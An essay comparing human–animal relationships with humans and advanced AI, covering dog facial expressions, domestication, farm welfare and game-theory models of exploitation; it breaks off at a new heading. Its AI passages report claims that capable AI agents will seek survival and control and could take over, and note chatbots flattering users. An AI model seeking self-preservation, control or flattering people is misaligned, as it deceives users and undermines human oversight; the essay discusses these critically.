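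The dolphin partnership is more fragile than the honeyguide one in another way. Only a few dolphins at Laguna work with fishers, and they learn how from their mothers and companions, so a single death can weaken the partnership. Almost any honeyguide seems able to guide, and young birds try to within weeks of leaving the nest. Even in areas where hardly anyone follows them to open bees' nests any more, honeyguides can still find the bees and still approach people.

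## How animals win human care

A honeyguide gets wax from people only while they want honey, but a pet cat can eat well for 15 years without working, because its owner is fond of it. When a stronger partner cares about a weaker one, the weaker one has less need to judge the stronger one's advice or be free to leave. Animals seem to win much of this care by triggering responses that people evolved for looking after babies.

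### Infant-like faces

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby, and that some animals benefit from the same response. Later experiments supported the idea by showing that people find babies with more of these features cuter and prefer pictures of dogs and cats that have them. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) point out in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* that choosing a picture commits people to nothing, so they examined which dogs people adopt.

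They filmed 29 bull terriers, mastiffs and similar dogs at British shelters. A stranger stood in front of each dog's kennel for two minutes, holding out a hand, and the researchers later counted how often the dog raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look bigger. They left out two dogs that had stayed unusually long. Among the other 27, dogs that raised their brows more often found homes sooner. The curve that best fitted the data was

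days in the shelter = 114 / *n*^0.515,

where *n* is the number of brow raises. It predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog with five raises, 35 days for one with ten, and 28 days for one with 15.

This evidence is weak. The researchers tested a dozen variables and note that none would be statistically significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. They also didn't film the dogs with the people who adopted them.

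Dogs that wagged their tails for longer waited longer to be adopted, although most people think of wagging as friendly. Waller and colleagues suggest that adopters may respond to an appealing face even if it is unrelated to how good a pet the dog will be.

### The eyebrow muscle

In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues argued that domestication had changed dogs' faces. They dissected six dogs and four wolves and found that the facial muscles differed only around the eyes. Dogs had a distinct muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, where wolves typically had only a few fibres. They also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The median dog raised its inner brows ten times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the strongest movements. Kaminski and colleagues think people, perhaps without realising it,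 took better care of dogs that made this expression, which gave those dogs an advantage in breeding.

But several wild relatives of dogs have the muscle too. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, found it well developed in coyotes. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, whose ancestors split from those of wolves and dogs nine or ten million years ago. So the muscle is probably much older than domestication, and grey wolves may have lost it. People could still have changed how dogs use it. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles have more fast-acting fibres than wolves'.

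It's also unclear whether dogs raise their brows to communicate. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, they did it more when a person faced them than when the person's back was turned. But in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) trained 21 dogs to wait at a window for food or a toy from either a person or a machine. The dogs raised their brows more often when there was only the machine.

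In the videos that Bremhorst and colleagues checked for eye movements, dogs always raised or tensed their inner brows when they moved their eyes. Only 6% of the recorded movements were brow raises without an eye movement. The researchers suggest that dogs in the earlier experiment raised their brows when they looked up at a standing person's face, which they had less reason to do when the person turned away. In the researchers' own experiment, the person sat with her head near the dog's height.

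This could also explain the shelter result. A dog that keeps looking up at visitors will raise its brows often, and people may adopt it because they like being looked at. Either way, the dog gets a home without having to know what people find appealing.

### A cry inside a purr

Some cats use a special purr when they want food. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues recorded cats purring while begging for food and while content, and played both kinds of purr to people at the same volume. Nearly everyone found the begging purr more urgent and less pleasant, according to *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). The begging purr contained a higher sound, like a cry or a meow, at 220 to 520 hertz, which overlaps with the pitch of a crying baby. When the researchers removed this sound from the recordings, the purrs seemed much less urgent.

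People without cats heard the difference too, though the effect was stronger in owners, so it doesn't depend entirely on living with a cat. McComb suggested that cats learn to exaggerate the cry once they find that it works. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how people rated a sound, not whether they fed the cat sooner.

Cats also seem to adapt their meows to people. Adult cats rarely meow at each other but often meow at people for food or attention, according to *Meows encode less individual information than purrs*, and the meows of domestic cats vary more than those of wild cats. A cat with a varied voice can try different sounds and keep using the ones its owner responds to.

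### Eye contact and oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mammals bond with their young. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues in Japan reported that it also rises when dogs and their owners look at each other. They put 30 dogs in a room with their owners for half an hour, did the same with 11 hand-raised wolves and people they knew well, and measured oxytocin in urine before and after. Oxytocin rose clearly only in the eight pairs whose dogs looked at their owners the longest. The wolves rarely looked at people's faces.

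In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into the noses of 27 dogs. Female dogs given oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin then rose. Male dogs showed no such effect. Nagasawa's team proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, and the affection raises the dog's oxytocin, which makes the dog look at the owner more. Kaminski and colleagues describe this as dogs having "hijacked the human caregiving response".

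The wolf comparison is weaker than it seems, because wolves that hardly look at people can't show what would happen if they did. Wolves also use staring as a threat. Later results have been mixed. In 2019, Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found no rise in urinary oxytocin in dogs or owners after friendly contact. In 2021, a team including several of the same researchers found a rise in pet dogs after contact with their owners, but not in wolves or dogs that had been hand-raised and then kept in packs. This suggests that living closely with a person matters more than domestication.

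People clearly grow fond of dogs, but it's much less certain that dogs evolved a hormonal loop to bring this about.

### Do pets take advantage of their owners?

In 1997 the psychologist John Archer argued that pets manipulate responses that people evolved mainly for looking after children, much as a cuckoo chick gets another bird to feed it. Biologists use a simple rule to explain why parents make sacrifices for their children. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

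*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely related they are. For a parent and child, *r* is 0.5. For an owner and a dog it is effectively 0, so this rule can't explain why people feed dogs, however much the dogs gain. Archer's explanation is that the urge to care spread because it helped children, and that dogs also trigger it.

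One reply is that owners benefit too. They get company, and many dogs guard or herd. The evidence that pets improve health is mixed:

- A 2017 study of 3.4 million Swedes aged 40 to 80 found that, among people who lived alone, those with a dog were about a third less likely to die over 12 years.
- In a small randomised trial published in 2001, 48 stockbrokers with high blood pressure started the same drug, and half of them also got a pet. Six months later, stress raised the pet owners' blood pressure less.
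- In 1980 researchers reported that heart patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year. A larger study in 2010 found that pet owners were more likely to die or return to hospital.

The real benefit is probably smaller than the Swedish figure, since people in poor health are less likely to take on a dog that needs walking. The trial avoided this problem, but it was small and measured blood pressure, not survival. Pets may improve some owners' health a little, but the evidence doesn't show that this generally outweighs the bites, falls and vet bills.

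An owner can be better off even if the pet does nothing for their health. Archer's argument is about evolutionary success, which is measured by surviving children and grandchildren. Someone who spends money that might have gone to a third child on a dog may leave fewer descendants and still be happier. The comparison with a cuckoo seems too harsh, because the dog's owner usually enjoys the arrangement and knows that the dog is not a child.

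### Cowen's dogs

The economist Tyler Cowen applied this mechanism to AI in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks.) He argued that babies and dogs already manipulate a superior intelligence. Dogs got people to love them, and people now buy them toys and surgery. People chose which dogs to keep, so the friendliest had the most puppies.

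Cowen expects something similar to happen with chatbots. People will recommend the ones they like, companies will make more of those, and humans and chatbots will grow fond of each other. A very intelligent system could also learn from dogs how to make people love it. Cowen therefore asks why so many people assume that humans and advanced AI could not reach a deal that benefits both.

In this analogy the AI is the dog and people are still the owners. The analogy fits a time when people decide which AI systems survive, already partly out of affection. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it complained, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

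Choosing the most lovable AI systems doesn't ensure that they mean well. If Waller and colleagues are right, a dog can win over adopters by raising its eyebrows, even though this reveals nothing about its temperament. Chatbots can likewise please people by flattering them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to agree with users. People also stayed in charge of dogs partly because no dog could outwit them, so the history of dogs offers little guidance about AI systems that can.

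### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, treats humans as the weaker partner in their relationship with AI. He told a conference in August 2025 that capable AI agents will try to stay alive and gain control because both help them achieve their other goals. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his view that a baby and its mother are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

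Hinton explained the idea more fully in an interview with Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton thinks an AI much more intelligent than people could take over if it wanted to, so developers have to make it not want to. He repeated the argument in 2026, to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, and at a science festival in Tenerife that October. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports him saying that the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being.

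Whether babies are the only example of a less capable being controlling a more capable one depends on what counts as control. Macaques in Bali get food by keeping people's phones until they are fed, which works even if the people feel no affection for them. But the macaques control only that exchange, while a baby can get its mother to reorganise her whole life around it.

### Objections to Hinton's proposal

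Parental care evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and an AI would have no genetic connection to people. Hinton answers that engineers would do for AI what evolution did for mothers. The example of adoptive parents and dog owners gives his answer some support, since they can care deeply about individuals they aren't related to. But evolution also maintained maternal care, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. An AI that neglected people would face no such penalty unless people or other AI systems imposed one.

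Even mothers don't always care for their young. On the early fur farms in Canada, many foxes ate their pups. Hinton says that mothers want the best even for a child who will never be as clever as they are. This is often true of people, but it doesn't hold for mothers in general.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct, as Hinton accepts. The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that researchers can, because maternal care depends on hormones and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, adds that a machine that only simulates caring may stop when its incentives change. Thagard's objection seems weaker, since people need the AI to protect them reliably, whether or not it feels anything. Boran's is more serious, because an AI that had learned to act caring only when rewarded could look the same as one that cared.

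A system that can rewrite its own code might remove the instinct. Hinton told Zhao that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their concern for their babies, because they know the babies would suffer. This is a good answer to the worry that a caring AI would deliberately stop caring, but it doesn't cover accidental changes. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would also protect that idea just as firmly. Hinton now seems less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reported in October 2026 that he had questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code.

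Hinton also expects that some AI might turn against people, and says the other AI mothers would have to control it. That could work if one system went wrong by itself, but it would fail if developers had trained all of them in the same flawed way.

Someone can care about you and still ignore what you want. A baby can make its mother feed it, but she decides what it eats and when it goes to bed. Dogs have even less say. Loving owners sterilise them, and some choose breeds whose flat faces make it hard to breathe. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

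Hinton accepts much of this. He told Zhao that "we're the babies", and that technology executives won't like the idea because they expect to remain in charge. But a good mother also prepares her child to make its own decisions, and nobody does this for a dog. If people would always depend on AI, a dog may be a closer comparison than a baby.

### Loved species and eaten species

Human affection does not protect animals in proportion to their abilities. People treat pigs worse than dogs, although the two have similar abilities. Pigs did no worse than dogs at telling a reliable informant from an unreliable one, although neither managed it. In 2021 Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen reported that four pigs had learned to move a cursor on a screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts. Yet people kill more than a billion pigs a year for food. Rabbits are an even clearer case, because people keep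 some as pets and farm others for meat, although both groups have the same abilities.

An infant-like face isn't enough to win human care. People eat lambs and piglets, even though both have big eyes and round heads. In 2018 Jared Piazza and colleagues found that people had less appetite for a meat dish when they saw it with a picture of a baby animal instead of an adult, but the effect was modest, and weaker in men.

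People may also adjust their view of an animal to suit what they want from it. In an experiment that Brock Bastian and colleagues published in 2012, meat-eaters thought a sheep or cow had less of a mental life if they had read that it would be killed for meat than if they had read that it would stay on the farm and graze.

People's affection for their pets can sometimes help protect animals that are no one's pet. In January 2024, after dogs had become common pets in South Korea, its parliament voted to ban the dog meat trade from 2027. The law covers farmed dogs as well as pets, but not other farmed animals such as pigs.

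The same selectivity is a problem for Hinton's proposal. A mother typically cares far more about her own baby than about other people's, and may harm others to protect it. Developers who managed to build a maternal AI would also have to make it treat everyone as its child, not just its owner or the company that made it.

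## When trust in people harms animals

People can harm an animal that accepts them, even if they aren't cruel to it. The animal may come from a place where nothing hunted it, or it may have learned to relax around friendly people and then met unfriendly ones. A farmer may feed an animal well because a fat one sells for more. Even an owner who adores a dog may have chosen it for a face that makes breathing difficult.

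### Island animals

In 1832 Charles Darwin landed on Saint Paul's Rocks, off Brazil, and found birds so tame that he "could have killed any number of them with my geological hammer", according to Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat*. Darwin suspected that animals on remote islands lose their fear because they have few predators.

Biologists measure this fear by walking slowly towards an animal and recording how far away they are when it flees. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, collected such measurements for 66 lizard species. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, especially on more remote islands. Lizards fled sooner if they were bigger or if people approached faster, but neither effect explained the difference between island and mainland lizards.

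The comparison shows that island tameness exists in lizards, but it doesn't show that a lack of predators causes it. Other evidence cited in the paper supports that explanation. After people moved some lizards to an island with fewer predators, the population became easier to approach within 30 years. On islands with feral cats and dogs, lizards flee sooner. Losing fear is useful where there are no predators, because a lizard that runs from every movement has less time to eat.

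Island animals can learn to be afraid, but often not enough to keep them safe. In 2007 Thomas Rödl and colleagues chased marine iguanas in the Galápagos that had never met a land predator. The iguanas became warier of people, but they would still have had to flee from about ten times as far away to have any chance of escaping a feral dog.

According to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, largely because tame species were vulnerable to hunters and introduced predators. Tameness is probably only part of the cause, because island species also have small populations, and a rat can eat a bird's eggs no matter how wary the parents are.

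### Wildlife that gets used to visitors

Wild animals on the mainland can lose their fear of people when those near them do no harm. *The Geography of Fear* used 12,495 measurements from 159 bird species across Europe and found that city birds consistently let people come closer than country birds. Some of this difference may be inherited, but individual animals also learn. The British Ornithologists' Union describes seabirds on one islet that let researchers come closer after several visits.

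Unlike the island lizards, these birds have some evidence that people are safe. But it comes from people who watch birds or ignore them, and the next person may have a gun. In the 1990s, poachers in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, killed many of the gorillas that had grown used to tourists. In 2018, a hunter legally shot a well-known Yellowstone wolf just outside the park, and a Montana official said its pack had shown signs of being used to people.

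In 2015 Benjamin Geffroy and colleagues argued that tourism could also make animals easier prey for other species, if animals that stop fleeing from people become bolder in general. This is less certain, because tourists may also frighten predators away. An antelope beside a busy road may be safer than one in the bush, but that protection may last only while visitors are there.

Some animals avoid harm by telling dangerous people from harmless ones. Maasai men in Kenya sometimes spear elephants, while Kamba men rarely do. In 2014 Karen McComb and colleagues played recorded voices to elephants, which bunched together defensively more often when they heard Maasai men than Kamba men or Maasai women and boys. But the elephants needed some experience of spears to learn this, and a poacher may not sound different from a tourist.

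### Fed until slaughter

On a farm, the person who feeds an animal often also sends it to be killed. Like Russell's chicken, a farm animal can't tell from its meals that the farmer plans to have it killed. A sheep that has learned to follow a bucket of feed will also follow it onto the lorry that takes it to slaughter.

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That is more than ten for each person alive, and 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the United Nations figures behind this total leave out the male chicks of egg-laying breeds. According to the news site Sentient Media, hatcheries kill about six billion of these chicks a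 year because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. The UN figures count fish only by weight.

Most farm animals die young. The following table compares typical ages at slaughter with how long each animal could live.

| Animal | Typical age at death on a farm | Possible lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing meat chicken | 6 weeks | 5 to 8 years |
| Pig | about 6 months | 15 years |
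| Dairy cow | about 5 or 6 years | 20 years |
| Unwanted male dairy calf | about a week | 20 years |

The last row applies only to some male dairy calves. They can't give milk and are worth so little that farmers may have them killed rather than pay to rear them, as *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom* explains.

Few wild animals live as long as they could, so the table exaggerates what farm animals lose. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment* (Scherer, Tomasik and colleagues, 2017) reports that wild buffalo can live for more than 20 years but on average live only four to six, and that warthogs can reach 17 but average less than three. Compared with these averages, a dairy cow lives about as long as its wild relatives, while a pig still dies much younger.

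Trust also matters less on a modern farm than the comparison with Russell's chicken suggests. A chicken in a locked shed will go to slaughter whether or not it trusts the farmer. Trust probably did more harm early in domestication, when an animal that feared people could still get away.

### Chickens bred to grow too fast

Farmers can harm chickens long before slaughter by choosing fast-growing breeds. Breeders have cut the time a meat chicken takes to reach a given weight by three quarters since the 1960s, according to *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health*. The fastest breeds gain more than 60 grams a day. *Environmental complexity impacts anxiety in broiler chickens depending on genetic strain* lists the results, including more sudden deaths, leg disorders and cases of fluid buildup in the belly. The birds walk worse as they get heavier, and they spend less time foraging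 and preening.

*Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* (Slegers, Hostens and colleagues, 2024) compared 113,380 Dutch flocks from 2013 to 2021. The table shows its estimates for three kinds of flock. The foot score runs from 0 to 200, and higher scores mean more and worse sores.

| | Fast-growing | Medium | Slow-growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age at slaughter | 42 days | 50 days | 56 days |
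| Birds that died on the farm | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Flocks given antibiotics after the first week | 14.7% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Foot score | 46 | 21 | 13 |

Per week of life, the slow-growing birds died less than half as often as the fast-growing ones. The difference in deaths looks smaller than this because the slow-growing birds were raised for two weeks longer.

Breed doesn't explain all of this. The slower-growing flocks also had more space, and farmers who choose them may look after their birds better. But other researchers have kept both kinds in similar conditions and generally found that slower-growing chickens walk better and have fewer foot sores. Their findings on deaths are less consistent.

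Even a kind farmer can't do much about leg problems that come from a chicken's breed. More room helps, but a chicken that is too heavy to walk comfortably can't make full use of it.

### Dogs bred for flat faces

People buy French bulldogs because they like them, partly for their baby-like faces. Breeders have exaggerated this look by shortening the muzzle, and in the dogs with the flattest faces, the soft tissue no longer fits properly and blocks the airway. These dogs can have trouble breathing and sleeping, and they overheat easily because dogs cool themselves by panting. Their exposed eyes are prone to ulcers, and many females have difficulty giving birth.

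*‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reports that flat-faced breeds made up 17.6% of more than two million dogs in British veterinary records from 2019. More than half of the flat-faced dogs belonged to breeds with severely flattened faces. The French bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old.

The same review reports that vets diagnosed 24% more disorders a year in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreeds, after researchers allowed for differences such as weight and insurance. Flat-faced dogs were more prone than other dogs to eight of the 30 most common disorders and less prone to two, with no clear difference in the other 20. These comparisons included many mildly flat-faced breeds, so they probably understate the problems of bulldogs and pugs.

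It is less clear how much sooner these dogs die. McGreevy and colleagues estimate a lifespan of 4.5 years for French bulldogs. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) puts their median lifespan at 9.8 years, using records of 584,734 British dogs.

The lower figure comes from *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, which used data only from dogs that had died. This method underestimates the lifespan of a breed that has suddenly become popular. If nobody had kept a breed until five years ago, every dog of that breed that has died so far must have died before the age of five, even if most of those still alive will reach 12. McMillan and colleagues avoided much of this bias by including 300,000 dogs that were still alive, so their figure is probably closer to the truth. Even so, half of the flat-faced purebred dogs in their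 data had died by 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 years for purebreds with medium-length faces.

People have known about the harm for a long time. Darwin wrote in 1868 that the heads of bulldogs and pugs might be called monstrosities, and some breeders were warning about the bulldog's health by the early 1900s. McGreevy and colleagues blame the delay in addressing it partly on money, since buyers pay for the look and vets are paid to treat the diseases. Many owners also assume snorting and snoring are normal for the breed.

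More affection from owners wouldn't prevent this harm to flat-faced dogs. A dog can show that it is struggling to breathe, but not that it would have been better off with a longer muzzle, so an owner who would pay for any operation it needed may still buy another puppy with the same face.

### The sausage in the box

Living with people may also make animals somewhat less able to manage without them. In 2015 Monique Udell gave ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten hand-raised wolves a plastic box with a piece of sausage inside. To open it, an animal had to pull a rope attached to the lid while holding the box down. Each animal tried under three conditions: alone, with a familiar person standing by, and with that person encouraging it.

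*Wolves found to be better at problem-solving task than domesticated dogs* (Yirka, 2015) reports that wolves opened a box containing sausage about 80% of the time and dogs about 5%, both when they were alone and when a person stood by silently. The wolves spent about 90% of each two-minute trial working on the box, while the dogs spent much more time looking at the person. With encouragement, four shelter dogs got the sausage, but still only one pet dog did.

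*Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test* quotes Clive Wynne, who has worked with Udell but was not part of this experiment, as saying, "We teach our dogs to be stupid". Owners scold dogs for stealing sandwiches and raiding cupboards, so an adult dog may leave a closed box alone because it has learned that human food is forbidden. An eight-week-old puppy opened the box, which fits this idea, but it was only one puppy.

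A dog that looks at a person could instead be asking for help, which is often sensible. If an owner opens the box nine times out of ten when asked, the dog gets more sausage than the wolves did with less effort. In *Factors Contributing to Successful Spontaneous Dog–Human Cooperation*, dogs fetched a human partner for a string-pulling task more often when they couldn't complete it alone.

But researchers disagree about whether the look is a request for help. In *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) gave wolves and dogs a container they could tip over to get food, then screwed it down. Every dog and 11 of the 15 wolves eventually looked at a person. In both species, animals that gave up sooner also looked sooner and for longer. Indian street dogs, which rarely get help from anyone, looked at people much as pet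 dogs did.

Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, tested whether dogs that get stuck just look at whatever stands out. Dogs faced an impossible task with a person nearby, with a cardboard figure of a man, or with nobody there. Pet dogs looked longer at the real person than at the cardboard figure, but they kept trying for about as long in all three conditions. If they had been relying on help, they should have stopped trying sooner when a person was there.

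Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer (2022), in *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, found better evidence that dogs ask for help. They locked either a toy or some food in a box and left the other within reach, so a dog that lost interest in the box had something else to do. Among 56 dogs, those that worked harder at the box also looked at people more. When the owner had locked the box, the dogs hardly looked at the experimenter.

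Both explanations are probably partly right. Dogs do seem to ask for help, but *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task* found that they were also less persistent than wolves raised the same way, even with no people around. Domestic life doesn't explain all of the variation among dogs. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested hunting dogs in five countries, and the highly trained German dogs kept trying for longer than dogs in Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu.

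The most important result for the animal's welfare is that Udell's dogs did just as badly when alone. Asking for help works only while someone is there and willing to give it. When an owner abandons a pet dog, the dog loses its food and the person it relied on to solve its problems.

### Was domestication a bargain?

Some writers think domestication left animals better off. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), Stephen Budiansky argued that certain species had in effect chosen it, because those that stayed near people survived and multiplied. Thornton (2019) reports that about 19 billion chickens and 1.5 billion cattle are alive at any one time, while the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627.

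Others describe domestication as domination. The anthropologist Tim Ingold argued in 1994 that hunters have to trust wild animals to show themselves, since the animals can stay away. Herders, by contrast, may take good care of their animals, but they decide where the animals go, which of them breed and when they die. The philosopher Clare Palmer objected in 1997 to the idea of a contract with domestic animals, because animals never agreed to one and can't end it.

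The growth in numbers is weak evidence that animals benefited, because a chicken with painful legs does not benefit from there being 19 billion others.

Defenders of farming can reply that a short life may still be worth living. *Animal welfare and society*, which sets out a sociologist's view, argues that the quality of an animal's life matters more than its length. But it also calls for avoiding industrial slaughterhouses, so it offers little defence of how most farm animals live now.

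Budiansky's account may be right about how some partnerships began, since a wolf near an Ice Age camp could leave if people threw stones at it. But "bargain" no longer fits a modern meat chicken, which can't leave while people keep changing the terms. "Domination" describes the chicken's situation well, though it is a poor description of a street dog's, because nobody controls where the dog goes or which dogs it mates with.

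It is more useful to ask whether people could treat the animals better and still get what they want from them. Dutch chicken farmers seem able to do this. Among the flocks that Slegers and colleagues studied, the share that were medium or slow-growing rose from about 6% in 2013 to 55% in 2021. If exploiting animals means treating them less fairly than is feasible, farmers who keep the fastest-growing birds are probably exploiting them, although some might lose their business if they switched and their competitors didn't.

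One objection is that a fast-growing chicken has lost nothing, because under the fairer arrangement it would never have hatched and a different chicken would have lived instead. This is hard to answer for anyone who thinks an act is wrong only if it makes a particular individual worse off. But the same reasoning would justify breeding an animal that suffered all its life, as long as that life was barely worth living. That seems a good reason to compare the arrangements rather than asking whether a particular chicken is worse off.

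### What welfare law adds

A chicken can't complain about its farmer or find another one, but the state can punish a farmer who mistreats it. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle and other farm animals in 1822. Two years later, campaigners founded what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which hired inspectors to find offenders. Because inspectors check for cruelty, the law protects even an animal that trusts people completely.

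Inspectors can also judge a farmer by results across many more animals than any one chicken could observe. In Denmark, farmers may normally keep up to 33 kilograms of chicken per square metre. According to *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, they may keep up to 42 kilograms if they meet extra conditions, including low death rates over seven flocks and no recent violations of animal protection rules. This gives farmers a reason to keep birds alive, but the reward is permission to keep more birds in the same space.

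Welfare laws seem to work best when an inspector can easily see whether someone is breaking them. The European Union banned bare "battery" cages for laying hens from 2012, and anyone can see what kind of cage a hen is in. Several countries missed the deadline, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled against Italy and Greece for failing to enforce the ban, but farms across the EU did replace these cages. The EU also forbids farmers to cut off pigs' tails routinely, but in most member states most pigs still lose them. Farmers may cut the tails if they have first tried other ways to stop the pigs from biting each other, and an inspector can't easily tell how hard a farmer tried.

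Animals can't choose the people who make and enforce these laws, or replace them if they do it badly. Lawmakers answer to voters, who include farmers and people who want cheap meat, so the law tends to be weakest where protection would cost people most. In the United States, the main federal animal welfare law excludes animals raised for food, and the government does not apply the humane slaughter law to poultry. Americans kill about 9.5 billion chickens a year, so these laws leave out the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Britain's Animal Welfare Act protects pet goldfish but exempts normal fishing.

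Most cruelty laws deal with what an owner does to an animal, but a flat-faced dog's main problem is the body it was born with. In 2019, the Netherlands began enforcing limits on how short a breeding dog's muzzle can be. Buyers can still bring in puppies from countries without such a rule.

Trade limits the protection of Dutch chickens too. The move to slower-growing breeds came more from shoppers than from the law, because an animal protection charity created a welfare label and supermarkets set their own standards. Dutch supermarkets now sell fresh chicken only from slower-growing breeds, but Dutch farms still raise fast-growing ones for export.

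## What limits a stronger partner's power to exploit

Welfare law can protect a farm animal because inspectors can punish its owner. If nobody can punish the stronger partner and it feels no affection for the weaker one, the weaker one's only protection is the stronger one's self-interest. For example, a farmer who starves a dairy cow gets less milk. Simple models can show how much protection self-interest gives, and some researchers have used them to study how an AI that cared nothing for people would treat us.

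### A model of sharing

Suppose a hunter works with a half-wild dog and gains an amount *s* from each hunt by sharing the meat. The hunter could instead keep all the meat from one hunt and gain a larger amount *G*, but the dog would then leave for good.

Let *d* be the weight that the hunter gives to the next hunt compared with this one. It is less than 1 if the hunter is impatient, or if the dog might die before the next hunt. Sharing for ever is worth

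*s* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *d*),

so it pays to share if *s*/(1 − *d*) is at least *G*. With *s* = 2 and *G* = 10, *d* must be at least 0.8. For a perfectly patient hunter, this means at least an 80% chance of another hunt each time, or an average of five or more hunts in total.

The weaker partner becomes less safe as it becomes less useful. If an ageing dog helps catch half as much, so that *s* falls to 1, *d* must be at least 0.9 for the hunter to keep sharing. A hunter with a *d* of 0.85 would share with the young dog but cheat the old one, despite being just as patient as before.

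Now suppose the dog is chained and can't leave. If the hunter can take 3 from every hunt instead of 2, taking is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and sharing is worth 2/(1 − *d*). Taking is worth more for every value of *d*, so the dog is unprotected however patient the hunter is.

Being free to leave does little for a weaker partner if its outside option, which is what it would get by leaving, is poor. If each hunt yields meat worth 6 and the dog could find food worth 1 alone, the hunter can keep almost 5 and the dog will still be slightly better off staying. Honeyguides are in much the same position when they guide hunters who hide most of the wax.

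### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A stronger partner can also reward cooperation just enough to keep it going. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

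In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. When the same two players meet again and again, each can reward or punish the other's last move, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Press and Dyson found that one player can go further and fix how the two long-run scores relate to each other, whatever the other player does. An extortioner with a factor of 3 makes sure that

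extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1).

Both players can get 1 by always defecting, so the extortioner takes three times as much of the gain from cooperation as its partner does. One strategy that achieves this depends only on the previous round:

- If both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- If only the extortioner cooperated, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- If only the partner cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26.
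- If both defected, defect.

Against a partner that always cooperates, this player cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. It averages about 3.73 points a round and its partner about 1.91, compared with 3 each if both always cooperated.

A partner that learns which choices raise its score will end up in this position. It scores 1 if it always defects, and as it cooperates more, its score rises towards 1.91 while the extortioner's rises three times as fast. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that made small changes and kept the ones that raised its score. It ended up cooperating fully in every run, though they did not prove that this must always happen. They did prove that a longer memory gives the partner no advantage.

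The extortioner can't take everything. When the extortion factor is very large, the extortioner's score approaches 4.33 and its partner's falls to 1, so the partner no longer gains anything by cooperating.

### Refusing an extortioner

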